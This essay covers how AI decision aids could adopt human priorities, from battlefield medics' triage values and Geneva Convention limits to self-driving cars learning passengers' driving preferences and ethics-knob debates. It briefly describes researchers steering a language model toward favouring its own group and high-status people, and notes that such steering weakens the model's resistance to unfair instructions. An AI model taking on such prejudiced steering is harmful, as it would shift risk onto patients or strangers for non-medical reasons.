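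Suppose a casualty has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if the medic reaches him now, and 60 per cent if she waits ten minutes for other soldiers to secure the area. Going now gives her a 2 per cent chance of being killed. On average, waiting leads to 0.1 more patient deaths, while going now leads to 0.02 more medic deaths. If only these two people are involved, a medic who waits is treating her own life as worth more than five times her patient's.

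The medic may give her own life some extra weight, since nobody has to regard their own death as just another casualty. But she took a job that involves accepting danger for patients, who depend on her to do it. The medical service could therefore cap the extra weight, much as a commander could set a range for the soldier.

A medic may also be cautious for the sake of other patients. If her death would leave six other casualties to die, going now would lose 0.12 patients' lives on average, so she should wait even if she puts no value on her own life. A questionnaire with no questions about other patients would record her caution as a high score for personal safety. An AI that copied the score would then make her wait even when there was nobody else to save.

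An AI should adopt a medic's personal-safety score only when she is the person in danger. If the AI directs a robot, her caution would make patients wait in order to protect a machine. If it directs other medics, it would expose them to the level of danger she accepts for herself, so a veteran who habitually runs into gunfire could commit a 19-year-old to doing the same. This second case is plausible because Dstl envisages an experienced medic's decision-making principles guiding other practitioners.

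### Searching for more patients

Choosing whether to stay with a patient or search for more casualties is closer to an ordinary medical judgement. Suppose that staying five more minutes raises the patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, while spending that time searching raises the chance of each casualty the medic finds by 40 points. If she values all of them equally, she should search when she expects to find more than 0.75 casualties on average. Two medics with the same values will therefore choose differently if one expects to find one casualty and the other expects to find half of one.

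If a drone has counted the casualties, the AI should use that count rather than copy medics' conflicting habits. It should rely on the medic's judgment only for questions the count doesn't settle, such as how much more priority to give an identified patient than someone she has not yet found.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) shows how designers could separate facts from values. It treats advice on whether to send someone for emergency care as depending on the probability that the patient needs it and on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad, the right policy is to refer anyone whose probability is above 10 per cent. The researchers gave language models seven such ratios in plain language and compared the resulting advice with the models' advice when no ratio was given.

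A stated ratio is easier to challenge than a score for caution, because a doctor who thinks nine is too low can say so. The ratio also doesn't have to come from the medic on duty. If each AI copied a different medic, a casualty's chance of being found would depend on which medic the AI had copied. Patients' chances already vary with the human medic they get, but an AI could apply one person's habits to hundreds of casualties before anyone noticed.

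Soldiers may be the fairest people to ask before a mission, when none of them knows whether he will be the patient under treatment or the one still missing. They would have good reason to choose a rule that gave everyone the best overall chance. But wounded enemies and civilians would have no vote, so the medical service would still have to protect their interests.

### Comrades, enemies and Article 12

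Affiliation focus conflicts with Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on both sides and allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Belonging to the medic's own unit is not a medical reason. The programme's premise that there is no right answer therefore does not hold here, even if medics disagree about whether to put comrades first.

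The best reply is that a medic's preference for patients she knows might only break ties. The British trials asked about patients with comparable injuries. A medic with two equally urgent patients has to start with one of them, and she may as well start with the one she knows.

Suppose a medic must choose between a comrade and a stranger whose injuries are equally urgent, and going second lowers a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. Over 100 such pairs, about five people die because they had to wait, whomever she treats first. All of them will be strangers if she always picks her comrade, compared with about half if she tosses a coin. Her preference saves nobody overall and shifts deaths to people outside the unit for a reason unrelated to their injuries. An AI can easily choose at random or start with the nearer patient.

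Loyalty has value in an army, and soldiers may fight better if they believe their own medic will come for them. But a medic who travels with a unit is usually closest to its casualties, so they already tend to get help sooner. She doesn't need to also favor a soldier from her unit over a stranger lying beside him.

The same rule covers merit focus when the patients are wounded soldiers, since blame for an attack does not make an injury less urgent. Ravichandran and colleagues give a civilian example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Their baseline AI treated the thief first because of his injuries, but when they steered it towards rewarding moral merit, it treated the other person first. The convention for wounded soldiers would not govern a street robbery, but the steered decision is still bad, because the AI has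 only a few sentences of evidence about the thief and delaying his treatment would punish him without a court's judgment.

The British trials also measured how medics weigh the length and quality of a patient's future life. Medics are qualified to give a prognosis, but the patient should decide whether life after losing both legs is worth less than life before. McVay and colleagues suggest a better use for such measurements, which is to help patients' advocates bring a patient's own priorities into decisions about his care. When the choice is between two treatments for the same patient, the AI should adopt that patient's priorities, not the medic's.

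### Recording a priority without adopting it

An AI can record a medic's affiliation score without acting on it. In the worked example, dropping affiliation leaves only personal safety. Treating the stranger first is 0.1 from the medic's score on that attribute, and treating the comrade first is 0.3 from it. The AI now treats the stranger first, but only because this medic is fairly brave. If her personal-safety score were 0.6, the AI would again treat her comrade first.

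Setting the affiliation target to zero is not a reliable solution either, because zero can mean different things on different scales. On the scale Adams and colleagues use for moral questions, an answer scores 0.5 if it is unrelated to a value such as loyalty, and zero if it goes against that value. An AI with a target of zero on a scale like that could favour strangers over comrades.

A hard limit works better. The AI would first rank patients by medical urgency and reject any plan that delayed a more urgent patient because of that patient's unit or conduct. It would follow the medic's priorities only when choosing among the remaining plans. The limit would have to allow for danger and distance, since a medic may reasonably treat someone within reach before crossing open ground. A medic could then cite danger or distance when the real reason was the patient's unit or conduct, so the service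 would need to check whether medics were more cautious when the casualty in the open was a stranger.

Designers can't count on the language model to refuse unfair instructions. Hu and colleagues steered one towards low fairness by instructing it to favour its own group and people of high social status, with reasoning that should "reflect your prejudices". They wrote this to test steering, but nothing in the method prevents its use in treating patients. Adams and colleagues found that models steered by instructions had trouble reaching low targets for values such as care and fairness, because their training favoured answers that rate highly on those values. The method Adams and colleagues developed is less affected by this, so it represents unusual people more accurately but also weakens a safeguard.

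Excluding some of a medic's priorities from the AI will make it less like her, and she may trust it less. The average loss of trust should be small, judging by the 5 per cent figure. Medics with strong loyalties may react more sharply, and a service that follows Article 12 has to accept that.

The refused scores would still be useful. If a medic's answers strongly favoured her own unit, an instructor could discuss this with her before she faced the choice for real. But medics, like soldiers with a slider, may answer more honestly in confidence, so the service could collect the affiliation and merit answers without names. If a whole group of medics favoured their own units, the service could change the training for everyone.

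## Cars that learn how their passenger wants to be driven

A person riding alone in a self-driving car has a stronger claim than a medic to have the machine adopt her priorities, because she is the one who saves time and may be the one who gets hurt. The car still has to learn those priorities. Many passengers have driven for years, so the obvious method is to copy how they drive. Engineers have also tried having people compare rides, move a slider, talk to the car or correct it.

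### Copying the passenger's own driving

To copy a driver, software records her speeds, following distances and braking. It then either imitates them directly or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how she weighs goals such as speed and safety. Both approaches assume that someone who drives aggressively wants to be driven aggressively.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption on 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course, then returned for a later session as a passenger. They rode through four traffic situations, each driven in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering because some people in a pilot study had recognised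 their own driving by quirks such as braking too early.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, measured by things like the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions. Depending on the situation, 80 to 93 per cent of them preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

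Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own, and the difference between the students' preferred style and their own was significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the other two, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The main statistical test also treated each student's four choices as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

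Even so, the study reveals a problem with inferring how people want to be driven from how they drive. A recording shows how a driver trades safety against time when she is driving. As a passenger she can't brake and doesn't know what the car is about to do, so the same gap in traffic may feel more dangerous. Recording more of her driving would only measure her preferences as a driver more precisely.

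Asking her doesn't solve the problem either. If she says "drive like me", she may think she drives more calmly than she did in the recording. A car that copied her recorded driving could then disappoint her, and she might feel that a more cautious car drives just as she does.

Later studies differ on how common this is. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, had people ride in a moving simulator along rural roads in dry and rainy weather. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rated their satisfaction out of 10, giving an average of 8.3 to a passive style, 7.9 to a car that kept strictly to the centre of its lane, 7.0 to a replay of their own driving and 5.7 to a sporty style. They recognised the replay as similar to their own driving only 48 per cent of the time.

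A replay also reproduces a driver's small steering errors, so people may dislike it without wanting a different trade-off between safety and speed. Haselberger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their own style, others in which they did not, and two in which the preference depended on age. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same conflicting findings in research on driver assistance. It also says that research on personalised cruise control commonly measures how well a model copies the driver without checking whether she is more satisfied with the result.

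### Choosing between two rides

A pairwise comparison avoids the problem by putting the person in the passenger seat and asking which of two rides she preferred. To learn from her answer, software usually relies on a logistic choice model, the same formula that predicted what the soldier would do when she ignored the drone's advice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

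A ride's score is the weighted sum of its good and bad features. Suppose ride A is fast but rough, with a penalty of 1 for lost time and 3 for roughness, while ride B is slow but smooth, with a penalty of 3 for lost time and 1 for roughness.

- A passenger who puts 0.8 of her weight on time and 0.2 on smoothness scores A at −1.4 and B at −2.6, so she picks A 77 per cent of the time.
- A passenger who puts 0.3 on time and 0.7 on smoothness scores A at −2.4 and B at −1.6, so she picks A 31 per cent of the time.

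If the software starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds of passenger, and she picks A, the probability that she is the first kind rises to 0.71. Unlike the soldier, she is not responding to advice, so her trust in the machine doesn't weaken the evidence from her choice.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that learns a passenger's preferences. Its weights for speed, smooth acceleration and avoiding motion sickness start at one third each and always add up to 1. After every eight drives of up to a minute, it compares pairs of drives and updates the weights. It picks the comparisons whose outcome is hardest to predict. These are usually informative, but a choice between two nearly identical drives is also hard to predict and reveals almost nothing.

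Mo and colleagues assume that the car can measure the passenger's emotions, and they count the ride with the higher average emotion score as the preferred one instead of having anyone choose. No people took part. The passengers were three simulated characters, each with a formula for an emotion score and three versions that differed in how easily they got motion sickness.

One simulated passenger, Alice, has an emotion score that depends only on speed. After 256 simulated drives, the controller had put between 0.865 and 0.983 of the weight on speed, depending on the version of Alice. This shows that the method works for the simplest possible passenger, but it also shows the risk of taking an emotion signal at face value. For the version of Alice most prone to motion sickness, the average sickness score roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.14 on a scale where 10 means vomiting. This still counted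 as a success because her emotion score does not include nausea.

The results for Bob, who dislikes both sickness and hard acceleration, are harder to interpret. His formula was the same in every version, but the learned weight on sickness was 0.81 when he was least prone to it and 0.03 when he was most prone. Acceleration also causes sickness, so different combinations of weights can explain the same choices. Mo and colleagues warn against reading the weights as Bob's real priorities. Someone who inspected his settings could easily conclude, mistakenly, that he minds sickness least when he is most prone to it.

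Zoey, the third character, likes speed but can't stand sickness above a certain level. A weighted sum can't represent a sharp threshold like this, so she needs a hard limit on sickness. In the version most prone to sickness, one of her four test drives crossed the threshold for nearly eight seconds, and her average score across the four fell from 0.7 to −33.

Comparisons also take time, and the passenger has to sit through rides she dislikes. The 256 drives add up to more than four hours. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) builds a "virtual decision maker" from records of real human driving and uses it to choose which styles to try. In simulation, this made the learning converge faster and reduced the number of unsuitable styles tried. But because the records show how people drive rather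 than how they like to be driven, the first rides may be more aggressive than most passengers want.

### Sliders, spoken requests and corrections

Someone has to decide what the positions on a driving-style slider mean. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a driving model with a style value that runs from −1 for conservative to 1 for aggressive. They trained it with the logistic formula on pairs of driving actions, using a scoring rule instead of people to determine which action was more aggressive. The rule gives points for speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also gives points for being close to that vehicle and for moving away from the lane line.

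A user who turns up the value therefore asks for all of these at once, and cannot request more speed on an open road while keeping well back from other cars. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the same value can feel different in different scenes, producing full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction. They tested the model in a simulator, where it safely covered 92 per cent of the distance on average, but they did not ask passengers whether the ride suited them.

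Passengers can tell a car their reasons as well as the setting they want. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that responds to requests such as "I'm late for work" and to a profile of the person's long-term habits. To link profiles to driving, the researchers had 30 people fill in a questionnaire and drive 20 simulated scenarios. The reward function for the requests is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort.

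A language model such as GPT-5 proposes the weights for each request and traffic scene. The weights cannot exceed limits that the designers set in advance for conservative, neutral and aggressive driving. Experts then revise the weights, and the driving model trains on the revised versions.

The language model also proposes a threshold for time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The safety term has its full value above the threshold and is zero below it. If the threshold is 3 seconds for a cautious request and 1.5 seconds for an aggressive one, a manoeuvre that leaves 2 seconds counts as unsafe for the first passenger and safe for the second. The passenger's request therefore changes what counts as safe, as well as how much weight safety gets.

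When a passenger says "I'm late for work", the car can infer that a minute is worth more to her than usual today, but not how much extra danger she would accept to save it. She might only want a faster route.

In simulation, switching from conservative to aggressive requests cut the average travel time from 47 seconds to 27 and lowered the share of successful drives from 71.6 to 67.4 per cent. Some of the time saved may be spurious, because a collision ended the drive immediately. Ten people compared the model's driving with recordings of the drivers it was meant to match, and rated the similarity between 7.0 and 8.7 out of 10. This is good evidence that the model can imitate a person, but Basu's students showed that people can believe they want their own driving style and then prefer another.

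Corrections are more specific, because the passenger tells the car what it should have done in a particular situation. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows the user a traffic situation and the action the car proposes, such as keeping its lane. If she would rather accelerate, the software stores a personal rule, such as accelerating when the risk in front is below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Personal rules apply only while the risk from vehicles ahead and behind is below 0.75. About 20 steps of feedback were enough to teach the system a "Sporty" style.

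On a simulated motorway, the default version completed every run without a collision, while the Sporty version did so in 80 per cent of runs. Sporty averaged 19.4 metres per second, compared with 16.9 for the default. Over a 30-second run, Sporty would travel about 75 metres further, a distance the default version would cover in 4.4 seconds. With one extra collision in every five runs, that comes to one collision for every 22 seconds saved. It is hard to imagine a passenger agreeing to that rate, and she could not have known from the corrections that she was choosing it.

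Chen and colleagues say that the threshold ensures preferences never override safety-critical responses. But the threshold applies to the risk at the moment of decision, so a personal rule can still make the car accelerate into a situation that the safety procedure can't get it out of. This probably explains at least part of the difference. Chance may explain some too, because RESPOND's success rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which is consistent with as few as 20 runs per setting.

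*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* recommends gathering feedback in real traffic while the assistance system is driving. This would capture what people want from the car when they aren't in control. But a passenger who is asleep or reading makes no corrections, and a system that counted the lack of corrections as approval could wrongly conclude that she likes how the car is driving.

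### What the designers still choose

All four of the systems that set a personal style leave important decisions to the people who built them:

| System | What the user can change | What the designers fixed | Before the system learns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness | Weight on collision risk; top speed of 25 metres per second | One third on each goal |
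| Wang and colleagues | Style, through requests and a personal profile | Upper bounds for each style | A style predicted from the questionnaire |
| Chen and colleagues | Actions in low-risk traffic | The 0.75 threshold | The default driving policy |
| Liu and colleagues | One style value | What counts as aggressive | Regular driving, at a value of 0 |

The researchers tested these personal settings only in simulation. People supplied driving data and corrections, and some judged recordings, but nobody rode in a real car that had adapted to them. The studies by Basu and Haselberger put people in the passenger seat of a simulator, but they compared fixed driving styles and didn't test a car that learns.

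Designers first choose what the passenger can adjust. Speed and following distance often share a single control, although they affect travel time very differently. A car that follows one second behind the vehicle ahead instead of two arrives one second earlier, however long the trip, unless other cars cut into the gap. A passenger who wants to save time should be able to choose a higher speed on a clear road without also making the car tailgate.

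Designers also decide how far each setting can go, and a limit may allow more change than it appears to. Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk so that learning affects only the passenger's other goals. Collision risk gets half of the total weight, and three personal goals share the other half. Speed starts with a third of that half, which gives it a third as much weight as collision risk. When speed's share of that half rises to 0.983 for Alice, it has almost as much weight as collision risk, so the trade-off between them has shifted nearly threefold even with the weight on collision risk fixed.

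The controller does have a separate safety check, which looks 1.5 seconds ahead and replaces a planned action if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. The full system had no collisions in its simulated drives. Still, fixing the safety weight alone does not keep a passenger from trading away safety. Designers who want to prevent that have to fix the ratio between safety and speed or set a hard limit on risk.

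Finally, the designers choose how the car drives before it knows anything about the passenger. Giving each goal a third of the weight at the start is no more neutral than setting the soldier's slider to the middle. Someone who took one 20-minute taxi ride a month would need about a year to provide the 256 minutes of driving used in the experiment, and until then the car would drive her partly by the designers' trade-off.

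A defensive driving style seems the best default, since it suited most people in both passenger studies. Passengers who want more speed can ask for it. Many will never change the settings, though, so designers should choose the default as carefully as if it were the only setting.

The experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describe a similar division of labour, in which designers build comfort, safety and efficiency into the car's planning and passengers help define what they expect from it. This doesn't settle which passengers' expectations the car should follow.

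### When passengers disagree

Mo and colleagues assume that the car carries one passenger, and Wang and colleagues give the model the profile of a single active driver. But cars often carry several people, who share a ride and face much the same danger but may have very different reasons to hurry.

Suppose Alice and Zoey, two of the simulated passengers, travel together and the car adds up their emotion scores. Alice's score is her speed in metres per second, so it can't exceed 25. Zoey's is between 0 and 1 until she feels sick, when it drops to −1,000 or lower. The car would drive mostly to suit Alice until Zoey was about to feel sick, and then entirely to suit Zoey.

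That might be a reasonable compromise, but it depends on arbitrary units. Dividing all of Zoey's scores by 1,000 would not change which rides she prefers, but the onset of her sickness would then count for no more than Alice going 1 metre per second faster. Comparing rides can reveal what each passenger prefers, but not how much one person's nausea should count against another's lost time.

If each passenger has a slider, the car could average the settings, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose one passenger wants a weight of 0.6 on speed and the other wants 0.2. Honest answers average 0.4, but the first passenger can raise the average to 0.6 by entering 1. With three passengers, the car could use the middle setting, which nobody can move towards their own preference by exaggerating. With two, it could use the more cautious setting, which has the same advantage.

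Always following the most cautious person would let one very anxious passenger slow everybody down, however small the risk. A fairer rule would let the car go faster than its default only if everyone aboard agreed, and any passenger could bring it back to the default at any time. Going slower than the default would need a majority, except when someone felt ill. This rule relies on the default being safe enough that a passenger who has to accept it has little to complain about.

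The person who owns the car or paid for the ride can reasonably choose the destination, but owning or paying doesn't entitle them to put the other passengers in more danger. Children can't agree to extra risk, so a car with a child in it should not exceed the default to save an adult a few minutes. It would be different if someone aboard urgently needed a hospital, because a delay could be more dangerous than the faster drive.

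Ignoring a frightened passenger can also make a car less safe for everyone inside. One of the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* points out that anxious occupants may override the automation or switch it off.

Asking for agreement works best among people who know each other. A passenger sharing a taxi with three strangers may agree to a faster ride that frightens her because she doesn't want to make them late. The taxi could ask each passenger privately when they book, or keep to the default.

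## Ethics settings in cars and the people outside them

People who share a car can argue about how it should drive, but a cyclist it may hit has no say. Some philosophers and lawyers want to give the passenger an ethics setting to choose how the car distributes risk between people. Most of their debate concerns emergencies in which somebody will probably die whatever the car does. Such emergencies are rare, and nobody in them is trying to save time, but they show how much a passenger may favour herself over a stranger.

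### Jane's defibrillator and Steve's car

In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) argues against the common view that devices are morally neutral. His main example is Jane, a fictional heart patient based on real patients' accounts. She has an implanted defibrillator, which detects dangerous heart rhythms and shocks the heart to correct them. Three years after the operation, it shocks her repeatedly during a meeting at work. The shocks save her life, but each one feels like a kick from a horse.

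A patient like Jane may later decide that she does not want to be resuscitated. Her defibrillator will override that decision unless it is switched off. Millar therefore compares the device to a moral proxy, such as a relative who speaks for an unconscious patient. An ideal proxy only passes on what the patient wants. If Jane can't switch off the device herself, someone else has a say in how she dies, so Millar wants patients to have more direct control over the settings.

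Doctors used to decide personal moral questions for their patients, and commonly lied to them on principle. Informed consent was meant to end this paternalism. Millar warns that engineers can accidentally bring it back when they build an answer to such a question into a machine.

Millar then turns to Steve, whose self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road. A child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can't stop in time, so it must either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If Google's engineers programmed it always to protect Steve, it acts as Google's proxy, even though Steve may believe he ought to risk his own life for a child. Millar thinks the owner or passenger should choose in advance, because Steve's life is at risk, not the manufacturer's. He considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out, even if the engineers happen to pick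 what Steve would have wanted. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, which makes the same case for general readers, compares the choice to an end-of-life decision.

Paternalism usually means overriding a person's choice for his own good. A car does this if it saves Steve when he would rather save the child. If it kills Steve to save the child, he might call that unfair, but it isn't done for his sake. Millar's charge of paternalism is therefore much stronger against a car that forces protection on its passenger than against one that protects other people.

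### What informed consent requires

According to Millar, medical consent counts only if the patient can understand the decision, chooses without undue pressure, has a reasonably full set of options and can change her mind at any time. A passenger would have trouble meeting several of these conditions.

Jane's cardiologist can tell her what her illness is likely to do and what the shocks feel like. Steve would need to know how much each setting changes his own chance of dying and a stranger's, and any estimate would be rough because such events are so rare. Millar dislikes unexplained defaults and wants users to activate such settings explicitly. But users could easily answer a compulsory question before the first ride without thinking, as they do when they accept terms and conditions.

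A doctor also talks to the patient and may notice that she is confused. Self-driving cars will carry people who could not consent to an operation, such as a drunk man going home or a ten-year-old travelling alone. These people are among those with the most to gain from a car that needs no driver. The owner could choose for them in advance, but then the passenger would not have chosen the setting.

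Pressure is less of a problem for people choosing a car's ethics setting than for soldiers, whose superiors reward boldness. Still, an employer might fix the setting in company cars, and a father with his family aboard might feel he had to choose maximum protection for them.

Steve can change the setting before any journey, but not in the milliseconds after the child falls. Jane's defibrillator also acts too fast for her to intervene, so speed alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. They differ because Jane knows whose life is at stake when she decides, while Steve doesn't know who will be in the road. A longer menu could let him choose a separate setting for children, but he would then have to rank strangers.

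The most serious flaw in the comparison is that the child never consented. Jane's refusal of resuscitation puts only her own life at risk. Millar argues that Steve should decide because his life is at stake, but so is the child's. One critic has suggested a closer medical comparison, in which two patients need the same organ. No hospital would let one of them decide who gets it on the grounds of informed consent.

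People do not have unlimited authority over medical decisions, even for members of their own family. Millar describes a Canadian case in which parents refused routine surgery for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they believed it would prolong a life of suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that their refusal was not in his best interests. If a court can review parents' decisions about their own son, a passenger's decisions about the life of someone else's child should also be open to review.

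When two people's lives conflict, having no stake in the outcome can qualify someone to decide between them, which is why judges don't hear their own cases. This is an answer to a reply Millar could make, that the engineers have an even weaker claim than Steve because they risk nothing. A carmaker isn't neutral, though, because one of the two people is its customer, and a public authority comes closer to being neutral.

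Millar's argument supports only Steve's claim to volunteer. If he is alone in the car and would rather hit the wall than the child, an engineer has no good reason to stop him. A car could let its passenger give her own life less priority than the default, but not more.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that lets passengers choose how the car weighs their lives against other people's. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, everyone's life counts equally and the car minimises deaths, settling ties by a default or at random. A passenger could change the setting for each trip, for instance when she has a child aboard. If she is in no danger and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the knob has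 no effect and the car minimises deaths.

The outcomes of real emergencies are uncertain, so Contissa and his co-authors also describe a continuous knob. Its position sets the weight of the passenger's life between 0 and 1, and the life of the person outside gets the remainder. At 0.6, the passenger values her own life at 1.5 times a stranger's. The car multiplies each person's weight by that person's chance of dying and takes the course with the lower result.

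Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. At a setting of 0.6, the car multiplies the passenger's risk by 0.6 and the pedestrian's by 0.4, then chooses the lower result. Swerving gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70 per cent, staying on course gives 0.28, so the car does that instead. A car that weighted both lives equally would swerve in both cases.

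The scale is more extreme near its end than it looks:

| Knob position | Passenger's life compared with a stranger's | Risk to the passenger above which the car accepts a stranger's certain death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 times | Never below certainty |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | About 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | About 1% |

Someone who moves the knob from 0.95 to 0.99 may think she has made a small adjustment, but the car will now give her life about five times as much weight relative to a stranger's when protecting her would kill the stranger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such settings, but they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. The limit would be easier to understand as a ratio between lives than as a knob position.

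Even at the middle of the knob, somebody has to choose a rule for the user. Suppose that staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 per cent chance. Staying leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1.8. A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which minimises the risk to whoever would be worst off, favours swerving because nobody then faces a risk above 60 per cent. Contissa and colleagues find this result counterintuitive. A person who did not know which of the four she would be would face an average risk of 45 per cent if the car swerved and 22.5 per cent if it didn't. That is a good argument for minimising deaths, but both rules are impartial, so choosing the middle setting doesn't determine which one the car follows.

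### Who answers for a selfish setting

The knob's main legal purpose is to move responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity for someone who causes harm in order to escape a serious danger. The danger must be present, the person must not have created it, there must be no other way out, and the harm must be proportionate. Contissa and colleagues think that a human driver who stays on course to save himself could use this defence even if several pedestrians die.

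A programmer in an office is in no danger, so his claim to the defence is much weaker. If the passenger chooses the setting, the decision returns to someone who can claim that her own life was at stake. The manufacturer would then be responsible for making sure the car follows the setting, and the passenger for the setting itself. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for a selfish setting.

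Necessity probably doesn't cover a setting chosen in advance, because Steve faces no present danger when he turns the knob in his driveway. Contissa and colleagues reply that he anticipated the danger when he chose. But they also hold that someone who chooses the outcome in advance loses another excuse open to a human driver in an emergency, that he only let the car continue and did not actively kill anyone. If choosing in advance defeats that excuse, a court may well ask why it doesn't also defeat necessity.

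The philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable ethics settings "a terrible idea" in the title of a 2014 article. He argued that a manufacturer does not escape liability by letting customers choose, since it designed the control and decided which options to offer. Contissa and colleagues agree that the manufacturer remains liable when the knob permits an illegal setting. Lin also objected that a choice made in advance looks premeditated. Unlike a driver who swerves in panic, one who selected egoistic mode months earlier decided calmly that a stranger should die in his place.

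Premeditation is unavoidable, though, if the car has to act on instructions. Engineers also make their choice in calm conditions. Lin's objection is therefore a reason for whoever chooses the rule to pick one they could defend to the victim's family. Many users may not want to choose, and Contissa and colleagues themselves describe the choice as a burden as well as a task.

Higher insurance premiums would discourage selfish settings, but they would also let passengers pay to put other people at greater risk. A rich passenger could easily afford the extra premium. The pedestrians this endangers would receive no compensation unless the car hit them, and if they died, the money would go to somebody else.

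### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the law should require the same harm-minimising setting in every car. They appeal to self-interest, on the grounds that nearly everyone is sometimes in a car and sometimes in the way of one. Their argument is easiest to follow with made-up units of risk:

| Type of car | Risk to its occupant | Risk to people outside |
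|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 4 |
| Harm-minimising | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that everyone owns a car and also spends time near other people's cars. A person's total risk is the occupant's risk in her own car plus the outsiders' risk from everybody else's:

| Her own car | If everyone else's car is selfish | If everyone else's car minimises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Harm-minimising | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

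Each person lowers her own risk by one unit if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever other people do. If everyone does so, they all face a risk of 5, when they would have faced 3 if all the cars minimised harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not solve it, because a person who was sure that all the other cars minimised harm could still cut her risk from 3 to 2 by making hers selfish. A mandatory harm-minimising setting solves it by changing all the cars at once.

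In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) summarises a smaller example from Gogoll and Müller, with three people in two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths and harm-minimising ones to 1. Those figures fit a case in which one person rides alone, two ride together, and either car is equally likely to be the one whose setting determines who dies. A selfish car kills the people in the other car, so one or two people die with equal probability. Harm-minimising cars always spare the pair, so one person dies. If everyone is equally likely to be in any seat, harm-minimising settings reduce each person's chance of dying from a half to a third.

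A rule based on the number of lives at stake also gives people a reason to travel together. Gogoll and Müller note that it might encourage car-sharing and that people could in theory pay others to ride with them for protection, though they think this is very unlikely to matter.

### When a mandate is worth having

The argument assumes, wrongly, that everyone faces the same dangers. Someone who is exposed to other people's cars half as much as in the example faces a risk of 3 if all cars are selfish (1 + 2) and 2.5 if all minimise harm (2 + 0.5). If her exposure is less than a third of the original figure, she is better off when every car is selfish. For a child who walks everywhere, the mandate cuts the risk from 4 to 1. So not everybody has a selfish reason to support the mandate, but those who lack one impose much more risk than they bear, which is hardly a reason to let them opt out.

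The case for a mandate disappears if the setting affects only the occupant's own risk. Suppose a gentle setting gives her a risk of 1 and a brisk one gives her a risk of 2 but gets her home sooner, while people outside face a risk of 1 either way. Counting the risk of 1 she faces from other people's cars when she is outside, her total is 2 or 3 whatever others choose, and her choice does not change anyone else's total. Requiring the gentle setting would protect only her, which is paternalism in the ordinary sense. A brisk drive along an empty mountain road comes close to this case. In a town, designers could approximate it by capping the risk to people outside and letting the passenger adjust only what has no effect on that risk.

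A mandate can also accommodate people like Steve. Suppose an altruistic setting exposes the occupant to a risk of 4 and outsiders to a risk of 0.5. The total of 4.5 is higher than the harm-minimising car's 3, so a law aimed only at minimising total risk would ban the setting. But the extra risk falls on someone who volunteered for it, and everyone else is safer. The law could set a minimum level of concern for outsiders and let adults travelling alone exceed it.

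The mandatory setting doesn't have to be strictly impartial. Himmelreich thinks that people should sometimes be free to put their own interests first to some extent. A law could reflect this by requiring every car to be programmed to give its passenger's life slightly more weight than a stranger's, with the same ratio for everyone. More people would die than under strict impartiality, but a passenger would have less reason to feel that her car was indifferent to her. The common ratio would still prevent the race towards selfishness that Gogoll and Müller fear.

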